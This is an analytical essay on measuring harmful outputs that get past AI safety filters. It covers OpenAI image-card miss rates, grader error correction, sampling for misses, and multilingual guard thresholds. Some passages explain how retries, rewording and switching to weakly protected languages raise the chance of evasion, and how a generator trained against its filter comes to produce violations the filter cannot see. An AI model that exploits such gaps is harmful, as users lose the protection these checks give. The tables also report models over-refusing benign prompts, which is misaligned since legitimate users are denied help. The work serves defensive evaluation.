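The EU AI Act requires that the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk both be "judged to be acceptable" (European Commission, *Article 9*). The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, a definition that Springlex's unofficial copy, *Article 9 Risk management system*, inserts into the article. Providers must also test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they set beforehand. A maximum residual rate could be one of these thresholds, but meeting it wouldn't establish that the remaining harm is acceptable.

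Article 9 applies only to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, so it does not cover most general chatbots and image generators. It requires providers to assess each hazard separately, which is sensible for any system because an overall rate can hide poor performance in one category.

### The ChatGPT Images 2.5 evaluation

OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, published on 8 September 2026, gives results by category. OpenAI wrote prompts intended to produce violating images, ran them through the complete system and sorted the results automatically. The table covers Sunburst, one of the two models tested. The last column is the number of unsafe images shown divided by the total of unsafe images shown and items blocked, which equals the miss rate if every blocked item was unsafe.

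| Category | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe and shown | Implied miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 4.7% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 0.6% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 2.9% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 3.8% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 0% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 4.8% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 3.7% |
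| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 6.2% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 22% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 6.4% |

The safety checks missed a much larger share of violations from wrongdoing prompts than from sexual prompts. Without the safety checks, up to 90% of the sexual prompts would have produced a violating image, but the checks stopped nearly all of these images. Only about 13% of the wrongdoing prompts would have produced one, yet more than a fifth of those violations got through. The residual rate for wrongdoing is 5.5 times the rate for sexual content, and the implied miss rate is nearly 40 times as high. Nudity is usually visible in the picture, whereas an image that helps with a crime may look ordinary, which could explain part of the gap.

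The implied miss rates are probably too low. OpenAI counts every blocked prompt as an unsafe generation blocked, but when a prompt is blocked before generation, there is no image to check. If only half of the blocked wrongdoing prompts would have led to a violation, the miss rate would be about 36%.

The card doesn't give the number of prompts. The percentages fit 193 sexual prompts with one unsafe image shown and 245 wrongdoing prompts with seven, though multiples of these numbers would fit too. With counts this small, the true residual rate could plausibly be up to 2.9% for sexual content and from 1.2% to 5.8% for wrongdoing. These ranges overlap, so the true residual rates may not differ. The miss rates almost certainly differ, because one miss in 173 for sexual content and seven in 32 for wrongdoing are too far apart to be chance. The extremism figures fit 39 prompts with no failures,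 which is compatible with a true rate of about 7%.

OpenAI ran the same prompts through Images 2.0, which showed unsafe images for 1.64% of them. Sunburst's 1.09% is a third lower, but none of the differences in unsafe images shown, including this one, was statistically significant. Some had little chance of reaching significance. In the sexual category, the count seems to have fallen from four to one, and McNemar's test can't give a p-value below 0.25 for a change that small. The new models did produce significantly more safe images overall, which is better evidence that the generator improved than that the filter did. OpenAI made 60 comparisons, of which 12 reached significance, and didn't adjust for making that many.

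OpenAI warns that the automatic labels may contain errors and that the findings apply only to these prompts and these versions of the model and safeguards. The versions have already changed, since OpenAI released Images 2.6 in November and lists a separate card for it in *Deployment safety*.

### Why a test figure is not a live rate

The 1.09% rate doesn't apply to all 4 billion images a week, because most people aren't trying to produce violations. Applying it would wrongly give about 44 million unsafe images. If one live image in 10,000 is unsafe before filtering and the filter misses 4.7% of those, as it did in the test, then 4.7 unsafe images per million get through, or about 19,000 a week. Both inputs are guesses, because OpenAI doesn't publish the live unsafe rate and the miss rate may differ in ordinary traffic. NIST warns more generally that risks measured in a laboratory may differ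 from those in real use.

For one determined person, the test figure can be too low instead, because that person can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − q)^n

With q at 1.09%, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts gets through is 42%. Using the rates in the table, the same calculation gives 23% for sexual content and 77% for wrongdoing.

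Real attempts are not independent. A prompt that the filter blocks once will probably be blocked again, since the words are the same and only the picture varies. In the extreme case, 1.09% of prompts always succeed and the rest never do, so trying one randomly chosen prompt 50 times has only a 1.09% chance of succeeding at least once. If each prompt has its own fixed chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 tries of a random prompt is between 1.09% and 42%.

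People also reword their requests after a block. If they learn from it, their chances improve with each attempt, and the true figure could exceed 42%. But a developer can notice repeated attempts. OpenAI feeds the image monitor's results into its detection of biological misuse and suspends the accounts of some users who keep trying. An evaluator who wants the probability of eventual success therefore has to measure whole sessions, as the paid testing of Anthropic's classifiers did, instead of deriving it from a per-prompt rate.

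### Looking for misses in live traffic

An operator can count the exchanges a filter flags but has to look for its misses among the ones it passed. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 random unflagged exchanges and find nothing harmful. By the rule of three, up to 0.1% of the unflagged traffic could still be harmful. In 10 million exchanges, that would be 10,000 harmful ones, ten times as many as the product in the example receives. Threshold B misses 200 a day, and a random sample of 3,000 would include at least one of them only about 6% of the time. To show that there are no more than 200, reviewers would have to read about 150,000 exchanges and find nothing harmful.

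Reviewers find far more misses if they sample by score, because misses tend to cluster just below the threshold. Suppose 150 of the 200 misses are among the 20,000 highest-scoring unflagged exchanges. If reviewers read a random 2,000 of these, they should find about 15 misses. Because they read one in ten, they multiply by ten to get an estimate of 150 misses in this group.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a continuous version that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. Pinterest hosts users' posts instead of generating content, but it has the same problem of finding rare violations among items people have seen. The system measures the share of views that go to violating content, so a post with a million views counts for more than one with ten. For each day's sample,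 it

1. gives every post a weight of views × (score + ε), where the score comes from Pinterest's safety models and ε is a small constant,
2. draws posts with probability proportional to their weights,
3. has a language model label each one under the written policy, and
4. divides the sum of 1/(score + ε) over the violating posts by the same sum over all the sampled posts.

The last step corrects the bias that the second introduces. If two posts have equal views, one scored 0.5 is about 100 times as likely to be drawn as one scored 0.005, so it gets about a hundredth of the weight. The constant ε gives even a post scored zero some chance of selection. The score determines only which posts get a label, so changing the enforcement threshold doesn't change what counts as a violation.

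In three policy areas, this sampling produced 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as many violating posts per label as sampling by views alone. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, it narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. When Dobi and colleagues made the simulated scores much less accurate, the interval widened by 63% but the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average. Favouring high scores more strongly, by raising the scores to the fourth power, made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using them directly, because the estimate then depended on a few low-scoring posts with very large weights.

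Sampling by score works less well for harmful items that score near zero. In the example, the other 50 misses are spread over nearly 10 million exchanges, and reviewers who read 1,000 of those would almost certainly find none. They would then estimate about 150 misses instead of 200, and nothing in the sample would show that the estimate was too low. If they did find one, it would represent 10,000 exchanges. The method is right on average over many samples, but reviewers may learn almost nothing about the filter's worst blind spots from any single sample. A second classifier that makes different mistakes can help them choose what to review. User complaints can also help, although Dobi and colleagues found that confirmed reports correlate only weakly with measured prevalence.

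### Grader error as large as the residual

Pinterest and OpenAI both use models to label samples, and those models make mistakes too. Let r be the grader's recall and f its false-positive rate. The measured rate of harm is

measured rate = r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Suppose the true rate is 0.1%, r is 90% and f is 0.1%. The grader correctly flags 0.09% of all items and wrongly flags about 0.1%, so the measured rate is 0.19%, nearly twice the true rate. Even a grader that is right about 99.9% of safe items is therefore not accurate enough to measure this residual directly. When harm is rare, false positives matter much more than misses, so Dobi and colleagues tune their grader mainly to avoid false positives.

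The same grader errors can make a filter look less effective than it is. Suppose a filter reduces the rate on a set of hostile prompts from an unguarded baseline of 50% to 0.1%, a factor of 500. The rates measured with this grader would be 45% and 0.19%, a factor of about 240, because the grader understates the high rate and overstates the low one.

An evaluator who knows r and f can solve the equation for the true rate:

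true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade other models. They estimate r and f from items that people have also labelled, and their confidence interval accounts for uncertainty in both those estimates and the test sample.

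For rare harms, that uncertainty is often too large. If the grader wrongly flags 3 of 3,000 safe items, its false-positive rate f could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.29%. With a measured rate of 0.19%, the corrected rate could be anywhere from below zero to 0.19%. More test outputs wouldn't help, because the uncertainty comes from the estimate of f. Under Lee and colleagues' variance formula, a team with a fixed labelling budget should in this case label about 100 safe items for every unsafe one.

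The denominator, r − f, is Youden's index for the grader. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when this index is small. A grader that flags 30% of unsafe items and 10% of safe ones has an index of 0.2, so the correction multiplies any error in the measured rate by five. The correction is also inaccurate if the evaluator estimates r on easy violations, because content that gets past a filter is likely to be harder for a grader too. This is one reason to draw the items for human checking from the same sample as the measurement, as Pinterest does.

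OpenAI doesn't publish its grader's error rates for Images 2.5, so outsiders can only estimate the true residual rate by assuming them. If the grader wrongly flagged 1% of the safe images shown and caught 90% of the unsafe ones, the true rate would be about 0.35% instead of 1.09%. If it wrongly flagged no safe images but caught only half of the unsafe ones, the rate would be about 2.2%. This uncertainty is larger than the difference between Images 2.0 and 2.5.

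### Harms that no category names

A grader can also miss a whole type of harm because it has no category for it. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A language model graded each test conversation on whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalised its replies. People who read the transcripts identified 30 recurring faults. Half of these, including losing track of the order and mishandling an allergy, fell outside the grader's categories.

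In one scenario, a customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy and says to confirm the order anyway. The grader had no category for faults in confirming orders or tracking the cart, and it filed problems with this scenario under brand voice. Across 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes describing such faults and filed 113 of them under brand voice.

None of the notes stopped anything, because the automatic pass/fail check didn't use the grades. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. In one batch of 100 conversations, the check flagged none, but human reviewers confirmed 23 faults. Rogan and Gladen's correction can't recover the true fault rate from a check that never flags anything, because the result is zero whether faults are rare or common.

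These were mostly faults in customer service at one company, and the researchers sorted the notes by keyword, so the proportions won't carry over to safety filters, but the mechanism can. A residual rate counts only violations of the written policy, so an output that causes an unlisted harm counts as safe. OpenAI's "other" category covers some unusual cases, such as compromising depictions of real people, but only those that its staff thought to test. Reviewers should therefore read some unflagged outputs without consulting the list of categories and record anything harmful. If the operator then adds a category to the policy, the measured residual rate may rise even though the outputs haven't changed.

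### A generator trained against its filter

Training the generator to produce fewer outputs that the filter flags can leave mainly the violations that the filter can't see. Take an invented generator that produces 100,000 outputs before and after such training:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe and flagged | 900 | 10 |
| Unsafe and passed | 100 | 100 |
| Generator's unsafe rate | 1% | 0.11% |
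| Recall | 90% | 9% |
| Residual rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The generator produces far fewer unsafe outputs, but users see as many as before, because training did not penalise the violations that the filter scored as safe. The result could be worse than in the table. If training rewards useful answers as well as low scores, harmful answers that the filter doesn't recognise may earn high rewards, and the generator may learn to write more of them.

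To measure the remaining harm, an operator needs labels from people or from a grader that played no part in training, on a sample chosen at random or by a different classifier's score. An operator who watched only the flags might conclude that the harm had nearly gone, because flags would fall by 99%. Switching the filter off would seem to confirm this, since the unsafe rate would rise only from 0.10% to 0.11%. Sampling by the filter's own score would also miss the remaining violations, because the filter scores them low.

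## Differences between languages

Both parts of the residual rate, the generator's unsafe rate and the filter's miss rate, can differ between languages. In an invented example, 2% of a generator's English outputs are unsafe and the filter catches 95% of them, so 0.1% of outputs are unsafe and reach users. In a second language, 6% are unsafe and the filter catches 70%, so 1.8% reach users. The eighteenfold gap is the product of two smaller ones:

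- Generator: 6% / 2% = 3
- Filter: 30% / 5% = 6

Raising the filter's recall in the second language to 95% would cut the residual rate to 0.3%, still three times the English rate. Lowering the generator's unsafe rate in that language to 2% instead would leave a residual rate of 0.6%. A developer has to run the unguarded baseline in each language to find out whether the filter or the generator needs more work, because a test of the finished product shows only that the residual rate is 18 times the English rate.

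### Why one threshold gives different error rates

A threshold set on English traffic gives the same error rates in another language only if the classifier's scores have the same distribution there. Training data can make the distributions differ. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on an open guard for prompts, describes two such failures during development. When trained on English, the guard missed far more translated harmful prompts than English ones. An early design then added translations of harmful prompts but not of harmless ones, and the guard learned to associate non-Latin script with harm. It scored the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe.

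Tokenisation can also shift scores. Tokenisers built mostly from English text split words in many other languages into more pieces, so a guard with a fixed maximum input processes less of a long message. A streaming filter that averages scores over 16 tokens, as Anthropic's probe did in training, averages over fewer words in those languages, so one alarming word may affect the average more.

Dialects, mixed-language text and local harms add to the problem. A guard may be accurate on the standard form of a language but not on its slang, and its training data may not include scams that depend on one country's payment system. The policy may also be at fault when a guard misses such a scam, because a policy written for one country can leave out harms that matter in another.

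A new threshold can correct some of these problems. If every logit in a language is 2 lower than in English, lowering the threshold by 2 on the logit scale restores both error rates. But if safe and unsafe items overlap more than they do in English, no threshold can restore both.

### Arabic models with and without a guard

Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, tested five chat models on 10,823 benign and 1,254 harmful Arabic prompts. They tested each model with and without Llama Guard 3, both as released and after fine-tuning on a mixture of helpful answers and refusals. Each cell gives the share of prompts refused without the guard and then with it.

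| Model | Original: benign prompts | Original: harmful prompts | Fine-tuned: benign prompts | Fine-tuned: harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 19.4% → 19.4% | 86.2% → 86.7% | 16.5% → 16.9% | 92.3% → 89.2% |
| Fanar 9B | 28.8% → 5.4% | 74.7% → 82.2% | 14.0% → 22.0% | 90.0% → 93.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.6% → 14.0% | 79.6% → 81.7% | 22.0% → 18.5% | 92.8% → 89.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.5% → 10.1% | 71.1% → 72.8% | 22.6% → 14.8% | 92.8% → 82.4% |
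| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.3% → 8.8% | 69.9% → 71.5% | 18.6% → 11.6% | 92.4% → 86.9% |

For four of the five original models, the guard raised refusals of harmful prompts by only 0.5 to 2.1 percentage points, a net gain of 3% to 10% of the harmful prompts that the model had not already refused. For Llama 3, the guard led to about 26 more refusals of harmful prompts and 369 more of benign ones. Llama Guard 3 does not officially support Arabic, so a guard trained for Arabic might do much better.

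With the guard, Fanar's refusals of benign prompts fell from 28.8% to 5.4%, and four of the five fine-tuned models refused fewer harmful prompts. A filter that only blocks answers cannot by itself explain these drops, because blocking can't turn a refusal into an answer. The guard may have changed the prompts, the models may have written new answers, or the judge may have failed to recognise some blocks as refusals. Zbib and colleagues do not explain how they connected the guard, so the table compares whole configurations and does not isolate the filter's contribution.

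Fine-tuning changed the generators much more. All five models then refused at least 90% of harmful prompts, but Llama 3 and the two Qwen models also refused about twice as many benign ones. ALLaM and Fanar improved on both measures.

The automatic judge, a version of Qwen3Guard, made errors larger than most of the guard's effects on the original models. In part of an audit, its estimates were 16.7% for benign refusals and 82.0% for harmful refusals, while human reviewers' estimates were 23.3% and 76.7%. Comparisons that use the same judge cancel some of this error, but probably not all.

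Zbib and colleagues also tested the original models, without a guard, on 730 prompts in several forms of Arabic. The table shows three of these forms, and each cell gives refusals of benign prompts, then refusals of harmful ones. Arabizi is Arabic written in Latin letters and numerals.

| Model | Modern Standard Arabic | Egyptian | Arabizi |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 10.8% / 94.8% | 31.3% / 95.2% | 45.0% / 70.0% |
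| Fanar 9B | 5.8% / 93.3% | 7.7% / 88.1% | 3.3% / 43.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.0% / 94.3% | 24.8% / 86.7% | 49.6% / 83.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6.0% / 86.2% | 8.3% / 71.4% | 14.6% / 22.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.0% / 88.6% | 7.5% / 73.8% | 8.3% / 30.0% |

In Arabizi, the Qwen models and Fanar refused far fewer harmful prompts, while ALLaM and Llama 3 refused nearly half of the benign ones. A single figure for "Arabic" would hide these differences. However, a language model produced the Arabizi prompts, and reviewers rated only 22 of 30 as natural or mostly natural. The judge was also less accurate on Arabizi (77.5%) than on Modern Standard Arabic (90%).

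Across all the forms of Arabic in the audit, 44 harmful prompts got no effective refusal, but only 25 of those answers were harmful. A model that processes Arabizi poorly may give a confused answer rather than a harmful one, so its unsafe rate may rise by less than its refusal rate falls.

### Seven languages and one judge

In *SEDATE*, Basu, Das and colleagues (2026) tried to make generators safer by suppressing neurons associated with aggressive text while the model writes. They used Llama Guard 3 to measure unsafe outputs in seven languages. The table gives the percentage-point fall in the unsafe rate for three of their seven models.

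| Language | Mistral 7B, base | Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 56.1 | 40.1 | 1.1 |
| Spanish | 53.9 | 32.4 | 1.7 |
| German | 52.4 | 26.5 | 1.9 |
| French | 48.1 | 27.5 | 2.8 |
| Italian | 52.5 | 26.8 | 1.8 |
| Chinese | 38.5 | 26.4 | 2.3 |
| Japanese | 36.9 | 28.1 | 14.6 |

These figures don't show which language was safest, because Basu and colleagues report the changes without the starting rates. A rate can't fall by more than its starting value, so the judge must have originally labelled at least 14.6% of the Llama model's Japanese outputs unsafe. The English rate could have started anywhere from 1.1% upwards.

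The judge may also be better in some languages than in others. If it has recall r and false-positive rate f in a language, and both stay the same after the intervention, then

measured change = (r − f) × true change

Suppose the judge never flags safe outputs, but catches 90% of unsafe outputs in one language and 60% in another. If the true unsafe rate falls by 40 points in both languages, the measured falls are 36 and 24 points. A difference like the one between English and Japanese for the base Mistral model could therefore come entirely from the judge.

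Llama Guard 3 is unlikely to be equally accurate in all seven languages, since Meta's list of supported languages includes neither Chinese nor Japanese. *SEALGuard* (2025) found that the recall of an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard fell from 58.8% on unsafe English prompts to 49.6% on prompts in Southeast Asian languages. Basu and colleagues did not check the judge's accuracy by language. Their human study covered only ten pairs of answers per language, and participants chose the better answer rather than assessing whether the judge was right.

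If the judge's recall differs between languages, it also distorts estimates of how much of the difference in risk comes from the generator and how much from the filter. In the invented example, a judge with 90% recall in English and 60% in the second language would measure the generators' unsafe rates as 1.8% and 3.6% instead of 2% and 6%, so a threefold gap would look twofold. To correct this, the evaluator needs fluent speakers to label a sample in each language.

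*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a test that used the human label wherever the human and the automatic judge disagreed. Safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English, although this varied by type of harm. The test also found that automatic judges still need human oversight, especially for subtle harms. These findings are only indicative, but they don't depend on one model being equally accurate in every language.

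### What multilingual guard tests measure

Many multilingual comparisons report only F1, which can hide large differences in over-blocking. *Exstill* (2026) compares a guard with four others on items in six languages. The guard was within a point of Qwen3Guard 4B at detecting harm but produced fewer than half as many false alarms on one measure. The guard's developer ran the comparison, and the F1 scores use the better of Qwen3Guard's two modes on each benchmark.

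Separate error rates are more useful than an F1 score. Across all its non-English test items, the guard in *X-Guard* (2025) caught 65% of unsafe items and flagged 23% of safe ones. Its F1 of 0.71 is misleadingly high, since a product with those rates would block nearly a quarter of legitimate requests.

In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested guards on rules from the AI regulations and policy documents of 13 jurisdictions. They wrote the test items in 13 language settings, including English, instead of translating them. Plain requests state the violation or a harmless counterpart directly, while professional requests use the language of technical or administrative work for the same content. The last column gives F1 on PolyGuardPrompts, a benchmark that includes translations of English prompts about more general harms.

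| Guard | Plain requests: recall | Plain requests: false positives | Professional requests: recall | Professional requests: false positives | F1 on general harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 34% | 3% | 3% | 1% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 44% | 6% | 4% | 0% | 0.85 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 67% | 22% | 21% | 2% | 0.89 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 94% | 27% | 72% | 0% | 0.86 |

Qwen3Guard does well on general harms but misses 96% of the violations in professional requests. Weak language skills are probably not the main reason. Some of the rules concern how companies develop and deploy AI, which most guards' policies don't cover. Zhao and colleagues gave gpt-oss-safeguard the relevant rule with each item, and its recall was much higher. An operator who wants a guard to enforce local rules should therefore give it those rules, or train it on them, before adjusting its threshold.

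A guard that does well on prompts in separate languages may do poorly on prompts that mix them, though this varies by guard. In the same study, Qwen3Guard 8B had an F1 of 0.77 on MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful prompts, but 0.56 on CSRT, whose prompts mix languages. PolyGuard-Qwen scored 0.78 on MultiJail and 0.81 on CSRT.

A safety filter does not always perform best in English. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a commercial filter for fraud and bullying on 2,332 synthetic messages. It caught 88.6% of harmful messages in English, 92.6% in original Ukrainian and 97.9% in Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian. The best comparison uses 238 English messages and their Ukrainian translations. The filter classified four messages correctly only in English and seven correctly only in Ukrainian, a difference that could easily be chance.

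False positives were somewhat more common in messages originally written in Ukrainian (4.3%) than in English messages (1.3%). All seven false positives in original Ukrainian were messages that differed only slightly from harmful ones. The filter flagged 7 of 36 such messages in original Ukrainian, 3 of 111 in English and none of the 12 translated from English into Ukrainian. Twelve messages are too few to show that translation made the test easier, but the result is a reason to include text originally written in the language being tested. A consulting company commissioned the study, and the messages imitate user input rather than a generator's outputs.

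An average across languages may reveal little about any one of them. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) reports that a classifier that stops speech in an unapproved voice had 96% precision in English and 95% in other languages, with 100% recall in both. OpenAI still warned of possible over-refusals outside English. The figures combine all non-English languages and don't include a false-positive rate.

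### Three remedies

Translating everything into English lets an operator use one classifier and one policy. The system

1. detects the language,
2. translates the text,
3. scores the English version, and
4. applies a threshold set on safe text that went through the same translator.

When a system translates text into English before checking it, the classifier may score the translation differently from text written in English. If translation preserves the harmful meaning in 90% of cases and the classifier catches 95% of those, overall recall is about 86%, assuming it catches none of the cases where the meaning is lost. Translation also adds delay and computation to every check.

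Creating HaloGuard's training data involved several translation problems. Translation models usually refused 5% to 20% of harmful prompts per language, and sometimes wrote the refusal in the target language. They tended to turn slang into formal prose, and one provider's Yoruba output often repeated words instead of translating. Automatic checks can also fail. In an Amharic trial, the checking model rejected 29 of 30 harmful prompts that manual review found to be accurately translated. A live translator could cause the same problems, and a softened translation would make a harmful message look safer.

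A classifier trained on many languages doesn't need text translated during use. HaloGuard's developers translated harmful prompts and harmless counterparts on the same topics into 46 languages, so that neither language nor script would predict the label. Too much translated safe text reduced recall on English benchmarks, so they limited the number of examples from each language.

In the *HaloGuard 1.0* training mixture, harmful prompts make up 45.4% of the English examples but only 25.4% of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean ones. If the guard learned those proportions, evidence that produces a score of 0.5 in English would produce about 0.29 in the other three languages. At a fixed threshold, this would lower both recall and false positives in those languages. HaloGuard's developers set a separate threshold for each label, which wouldn't correct a shift between languages.

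Training a guard on some languages can also help it with others. *CREST* (2025) reports that its larger guard outscored the other tested guards on F1 in most high-resource languages, including French, Italian and Portuguese, which it was not trained on. *PolyGuard* (2025) trained on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages and reports results 5.5% better than existing guards. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.891 on English prompts and 0.881 across all its languages combined. These results don't separate misses from false positives.

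The third remedy is for the operator to set a separate threshold for each language by applying the quantile method to safe items in that language. Basu and colleagues' method allows this, using the 99th percentile of an internal signal on benign text. Their non-English benign text was machine-translated, so it may not represent what people write in those languages.

By the rule of three, an operator needs about 3,000 safe items per language for 95% confidence in a 0.1% target, or about 90,000 for 30 languages. But the 95% applies to each language separately. If the operator sets each language's threshold at the highest score among its safe items, one or two of the 30 languages will on average exceed the target, and the chance that at least one does is about 79%. For 95% confidence that all 30 meet the target, the operator needs about 6,400 items per language, or 192,000 in total.

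With 10,000 items per language, or 300,000 in total, the operator could use the fifth-highest score instead and lose less recall. The 95% confidence would still apply to each language separately. If the items come from ordinary traffic, people need to check only the highest-scoring ones and remove any that are harmful. For a language with few users, the operator may need to use one threshold for a group of similar languages, although the combined rate can then hide a high rate in one of them.

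Per-language thresholds also depend on language detection, which is unreliable for short messages. The classifier may score mixed-language text differently from text in any of its component languages, so if such text is common, the operator should give it a separate reference set. People seeking harmful content can switch to the language with the weakest protection, so improving protection in English alone may not stop them.

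### One threshold, equal false positives or equal recall

Setting a separate threshold for each language requires deciding what to make equal across languages. As an invented example, suppose a classifier's scores for safe and unsafe items each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In English, safe items average 0 and unsafe items 4.74. In a second language, they average 0.5 and 3.74, so the classifier separates them less well. The English threshold is 3.09, which gives a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a recall of 95%. The table gives the options for the second language.

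| Rule | Threshold | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same threshold as English | 3.09 | 0.5% | 74% |
| Same false-positive rate | 3.59 | 0.1% | 56% |
| Same recall | 2.10 | 5.5% | 95% |

If the classifier uses the same threshold for both languages, speakers of the second language get more wrongful blocks and less protection than English speakers. Adjusting their threshold to match the English false-positive rate reduces their protection further. Adjusting it to match English recall wrongly blocks 55,000 of every million safe exchanges, compared with 1,000 in English. Only a better classifier can remove both disadvantages.

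The best argument for using one threshold in every language comes from the cost rule. If scores are calibrated in every language, so that 0.2 always means a 20% chance of harm, and each kind of error does the same damage in every language, one threshold minimizes the total damage from errors. It also treats items alike when they are equally likely to be harmful. But an operator can't assume that scores are calibrated in every language, and if they aren't, a single threshold can treat equally risky items differently depending on their language.

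Equal false-positive rates give people with legitimate requests the same chance of a wrongful block in every language. The operator can set these rates without collecting harmful examples, which may be scarce in smaller languages. But a language in which the classifier performs poorly can end up with very little protection.

Equal recall across languages prioritises the people whom harmful outputs could hurt. It is easiest to justify for severe harms, where a miss is far worse than a wrongful block. It requires representative harmful items in each language, and it doesn't equalise the residual rate if the generators' unsafe rates differ. With 95% recall in both languages, unsafe rates of 2% and 6% give residual rates of 0.1% and 0.3%. To reach 0.1% in the second language, the filter would need 98.3% recall.

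For most blocking filters, equal false-positive rates across languages are a practical starting point. The operator should then measure recall in each language and set a minimum for serious harms. If no threshold meets both limits in a given language, that language needs a better classifier or a different response to flags, such as human review.

### Why precision and error rates cannot all be equal

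An operator might also want a flag to be equally reliable in every language, which would mean equal precision as well as equal recall and false-positive rates. An imperfect filter generally can't achieve all three when base rates differ. The table shows 10,000 outputs in each language, with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate in both.

| | English | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe outputs | 200 | 600 |
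| Unsafe outputs flagged | 190 | 570 |
| Safe outputs flagged | 98 | 94 |
| Precision | 66% | 86% |

The filter's error rates are the same in both languages, but a flag in the second language is more likely to be right because a larger share of the outputs there are unsafe. With recall still at 95%, precision there would fall to 66% only if the filter flagged 294 safe outputs instead of 94, which would raise the false-positive rate from 1% to 3.1%.

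Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in 2017 in a study of scores that predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Rearranging the definition of precision gives

F = π / (1 − π) × (1 − precision) / precision × R

where F is the false-positive rate, π is the base rate and R is recall. If precision and recall are the same in two languages but π differs, F must differ too. The exceptions are a filter that never flags a safe item and one that catches nothing.

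Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a related result about scores in 2016. Suppose scores are calibrated in both languages, so the average score in each equals its base rate. Suppose also that unsafe items have the same average score, a, in both languages, and safe items have the same average, b. Then

π × a + (1 − π) × b = π

has to hold for both base rates, here 2% and 6%. That is possible only if a is 1 and b is 0, which means perfect prediction. Calibrating an imperfect classifier in each language therefore leaves a difference between the languages in the average score of safe items, unsafe items or both.

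Two languages with equally accurate filters can differ widely in precision if harmful messages are more common in one than in the other. For English messages about social engineering, Tuzhykov's cautious lower estimates of precision were 8.3% if one message in 100 is harmful and 49.9% if one in ten is.

For a filter that only blocks, equal precision is usually the least important of the three. In the example, equalizing precision would wrongly block three times as many safe outputs in the second language without catching any more unsafe ones. Precision matters more when a flag can lead to a ban or a report to the authorities, because it determines how many of the people affected did nothing wrong. The operator can then require human review before any penalty and give more of the reviewers' time to languages where flags are less often correct.
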